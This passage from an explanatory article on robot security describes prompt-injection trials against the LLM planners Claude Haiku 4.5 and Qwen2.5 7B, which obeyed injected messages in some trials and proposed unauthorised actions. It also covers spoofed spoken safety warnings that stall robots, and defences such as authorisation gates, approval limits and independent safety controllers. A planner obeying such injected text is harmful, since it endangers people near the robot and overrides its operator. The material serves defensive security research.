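2. The operator confirms the record, and the software signs it with the operator's key.
3. The planner reads the mission and the robot's surroundings, then proposes an action.
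4. Other software puts the proposal in a standard form and notes where each part came from. Text seen by the camera may describe the surroundings, but it can't change the mission.
5. The authorisation gate compares the proposal with the signed record. It refuses Room 103.
6. A separate safety gate checks for physical danger, and the robot moves only if both gates agree.

If Room 101 really is closed, the robot can ask the operator for a new signed mission. The signature covers the whole mission, so the operator doesn't need to approve each movement, as they would if they had to sign every command on a phone.

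The researchers first wrote 11 unauthorised actions that were physically safe. A safety gate alone allowed all 11. With an authorisation gate added, the system stopped all 11 and still allowed seven legitimate actions.

The researchers then attacked two planners, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model Qwen2.5 7B, in 240 trials. Half the trials used prepared messages, and in the other half a second model revised the message after each response.

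| Planner | Prepared messages | Revised messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Obeyed in 11 of 60 | Obeyed in 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Obeyed in 50 of 60 | Obeyed in 36 of 60 |

The planners proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the gate blocked them all. Attacks on the mission's goal, such as the false room number, worked on Claude in 1 of 20 trials and on Qwen in 16 of 20. But Claude was far from safe in general, since it picked the wrong object in 17 of 20 trials.

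The perfect score of 109 refusals mainly shows that the program worked as written. A program that compares "Room 103" with a list containing only "Room 101" should refuse every time, however clever the message that fooled the planner. That reliability is the attraction of such a gate. The test used only symbolic actions, with no robot or simulator, and its seven legitimate actions are far too few to show how often the gate would block legitimate work.

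### The record has to be right

One test exposed the gate's main weakness. The robot was supposed to return to its base only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the mission record left out that condition, so the gate allowed an unjustified return. When the researchers added the condition and repeated the action, the gate blocked it.

The same would happen if an operator signed for the wrong room or granted access to a whole floor for convenience. The gate also depends on accurate location data. If the location system reports Room 101 when the robot is in Room 103, the gate will approve a delivery to the wrong place.

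A hospital delivery is easy to describe in such a record, but "tidy the kitchen" is harder because the owner hasn't said which objects the robot may move or whether it may open the drawer with the knives. A robot could ask about each object, but few owners would answer patiently. A broad permission to move anything in the kitchen except a short list of items, such as knives, medicine and the stove, would probably work better. A hijacked robot could still put the cups in the bin, but most people could accept that risk.

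### People who approve everything

When a gate can't determine whether to allow an action, it can refer the request to a person. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest requiring more approval for riskier actions: one operator for an ordinary trip, an operator and a supervisor for a restricted area, and several authorised people for something like disabling a safety device. Each approval should apply to one mission and one action, so that permission to enter one room doesn't extend to others.

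The usual objection to approval prompts is that people accept them by habit. Suppose a household robot asks its owner for approval 20 times a day, and an attacker causes one of those requests in a year. The other 7,299 deserve a yes, so by the time the hostile one appears, the owner has probably stopped reading them. If the robot asks only before unlocking a door or starting a remote video call, perhaps twice a week, the hostile request is one of 104 and concerns something the owner is likely to care about.

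Fewer prompts therefore improve security as well as convenience. AuthGuard-R asks for confirmation once, before the mission starts, when no stranger's text has yet reached the planner. The wording of the prompt also matters, as the second attack on Gemini showed, so the gate rather than the planner should write the question, for example "Unlock the front door now?"

Asking a person to confirm is a poor defence for actions that happen quickly. Nobody can approve a robot arm's movements several times a second, and a driver shouldn't have to read a confirmation prompt on a busy road.

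### Limits that don't depend on the planner

Feng and colleagues argue that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement, so checking a robot's language isn't enough. They recommend safeguards that can block an unsafe command while the robot is moving, including hardware suited to the machine and its risks.

An independent safety controller is a small computer whose only job is to measure the robot's speed and the force in its joints, and to cut or reduce the power when either goes too high. The planner's computer needs to be separate from the controller and unable to change the controller's software, a barrier the Jeep lacked between its radio and its brakes.

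For an arm near a person, a fixed speed limit may be too slow at a distance or too fast close up. Engineers can use a control barrier function, a formula that stays positive as long as the machine is in a safe state. Suppose the arm must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still, and *d* is the distance between them. One possible rule limits the speed of approach, *v*, to:

*v* ≤ *k*(*d* − 0.5)

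If *k* is 1 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second from 2 metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away, and it must stop at half a metre. The controller applies this rule to every command, whether it comes from the owner, a planning error or an attacker.

The rule depends on measuring *d* accurately. Feng and colleagues note that attackers can falsify laser sensor readings and satellite positioning. A limit on where a robot may go has the same weakness, because it depends on knowing where the robot is. Limits on speed and force depend less on the outside world, because the controller can measure both inside the machine. They remain useful when the other measurements fail, since an arm moving at half the speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy.

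Controller delay also matters. If the controller takes a tenth of a second to respond, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres before it begins to brake. Makers should therefore test the whole system, from sensor to motor, not just the computer's speed.

These limits do little for machines that can cause harm without force. A lock needs no more force to let in a burglar than to let in the owner, and a camera can film someone without moving. Makers of such machines have to rely on the authorisation gate or on a button that someone must press in person.

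### False warnings that keep a robot stopped

An attacker can abuse an emergency stop, even though stopping seems like the safest response to any doubt. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) used a simulated household robot and four models to test what happens when a stranger plays a false safety warning near a robot that listens for spoken instructions. The attack doesn't need to get around the model's safety training, because a well-trained robot is supposed to stop when someone shouts a warning.

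Without any defence, the four models stopped for between 9.6% and 40.4% of the false warnings. The five most effective warnings stopped them 67.6% of the time on average. Telling the models to treat everything they heard as unreliable lowered that average to 11.7%, but all four then responded to fewer than 7% of hazard warnings, so a person shouting that a child was in the way would usually have had no effect.

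Some robots didn't stop but still got little done, so a maker that counted only full stops would have thought the defence worked well. With the same instruction, the Qwen model stopped in only 10% of trials but interrupted its task in 98%, most often to acknowledge the warning. It often interrupted its task without an attack too, so the false warnings accounted for about 31 of those 98 percentage points.

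Steinberg and Gal tried seven sets of instructions, and none solved the problem. The models also treated different warnings as independent evidence of danger, even though one loudspeaker can produce them all. Backup sensors have the same weakness when an attacker can reach more than one of them.

The researchers recommend checking who is speaking before the words reach the model, or using a separate system to judge warnings, though they tested neither. Checking the speaker could block a valid warning, since the person who sees a child behind the robot may be a visitor. It would probably be better to let anyone's warning slow the robot while the safety controller checks its own sensors. A button on the robot's body could still stop it completely. An attacker with a loudspeaker could then delay the robot's work but would have to walk up to the robot to stop it.

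Steinberg and Gal argue that operators will learn to ignore a robot that keeps calling for help, though they didn't measure this. If they are right, an attacker could trigger false alarms until nobody comes to check before attacking.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. The Jeep lost power on a highway with a truck behind it, and a humanoid robot that loses power falls over. A hospital robot can also do harm if it stops while carrying urgent medicine or in front of a fire exit.

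AuthGuard-R refuses ordinary actions when its own checks fail, but its design allows a few emergency actions that the operator has approved in advance. The robot may stop, release a dangerous grip, return to a marked safe place or ask a person for help. Allowing these actions is more sensible than always cutting the power, as long as each is allowed only under narrow conditions. Otherwise a false emergency could keep sending the robot back to its safe place and delay its work. Chepuri and Srivastava list this kind of delay as an attack, but none of the six attack types they tried on the planners was designed to cause it.

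### Does the model fail, or the machine?

How much to spend on each defence depends partly on where these systems are most likely to fail. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, describe two common answers. Some researchers see a vulnerable brain and study jailbreaks and prompt injection. Others see a fragile body and study sensors, controllers and hardware, as engineers did long before language models. Ma and colleagues think that both miss many failures, which come from a mismatch between the two. They give four reasons:

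- **A sensible plan can be physically unsafe.** Words leave out force, friction and timing, so a plan can match the user's intention and still end in a collision.
- **The same action can have different results.** Switching on a heater is harmless until someone hangs laundry on it.
- **Small errors grow.** A slightly wrong camera reading can lead to a worse plan and then a much worse movement, because each part rarely passes on how uncertain it is.
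- **Safe steps can add up to a dangerous result.** The malicious plan that put detergent in a coffee maker worked this way.

Feng and colleagues agree that failures usually spread beyond the part where they begin. This explains well how a bad decision becomes an injury, and why a maker can't establish that a robot is safe by testing its model and motors separately. It is less convincing on how attackers get in, since much of it applies equally to accidents.

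Publicly known takeovers suggest that the systems around an AI model are a greater weakness than the model itself. The researchers who took complete control of Unitree's robots exploited missing logins and shared keys, and didn't have to fool a language model. In the Gemini attacks, the attackers got in through the model but could use only the tools it already had. Nobody seems to have counted real attacks in a way that would settle the question. A count of published flaws wouldn't settle it, because researchers find the most flaws where they look hardest.

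An ordinary flaw can also let an attacker bypass the newer defences. Chepuri and Srivastava assume that an attacker can't send commands from beyond the gate. But the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's G1 EDU put the attacker on the computer that controls movement, so the attacker's commands would not have passed through a gate between the planner and that computer. A maker with a limited budget should therefore close the open services and replace the shared keys before it buys an elaborate defence against prompt injection, because those repairs are cheap and the other defences depend on them.

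Once a maker has done that, Ma and colleagues' argument becomes more important. They say that checking an action only before it starts isn't enough in a world that keeps changing. A gate may correctly approve a robot's trip across an empty room two seconds before a child walks in, so the speed and force limits have to keep working until the robot has stopped.
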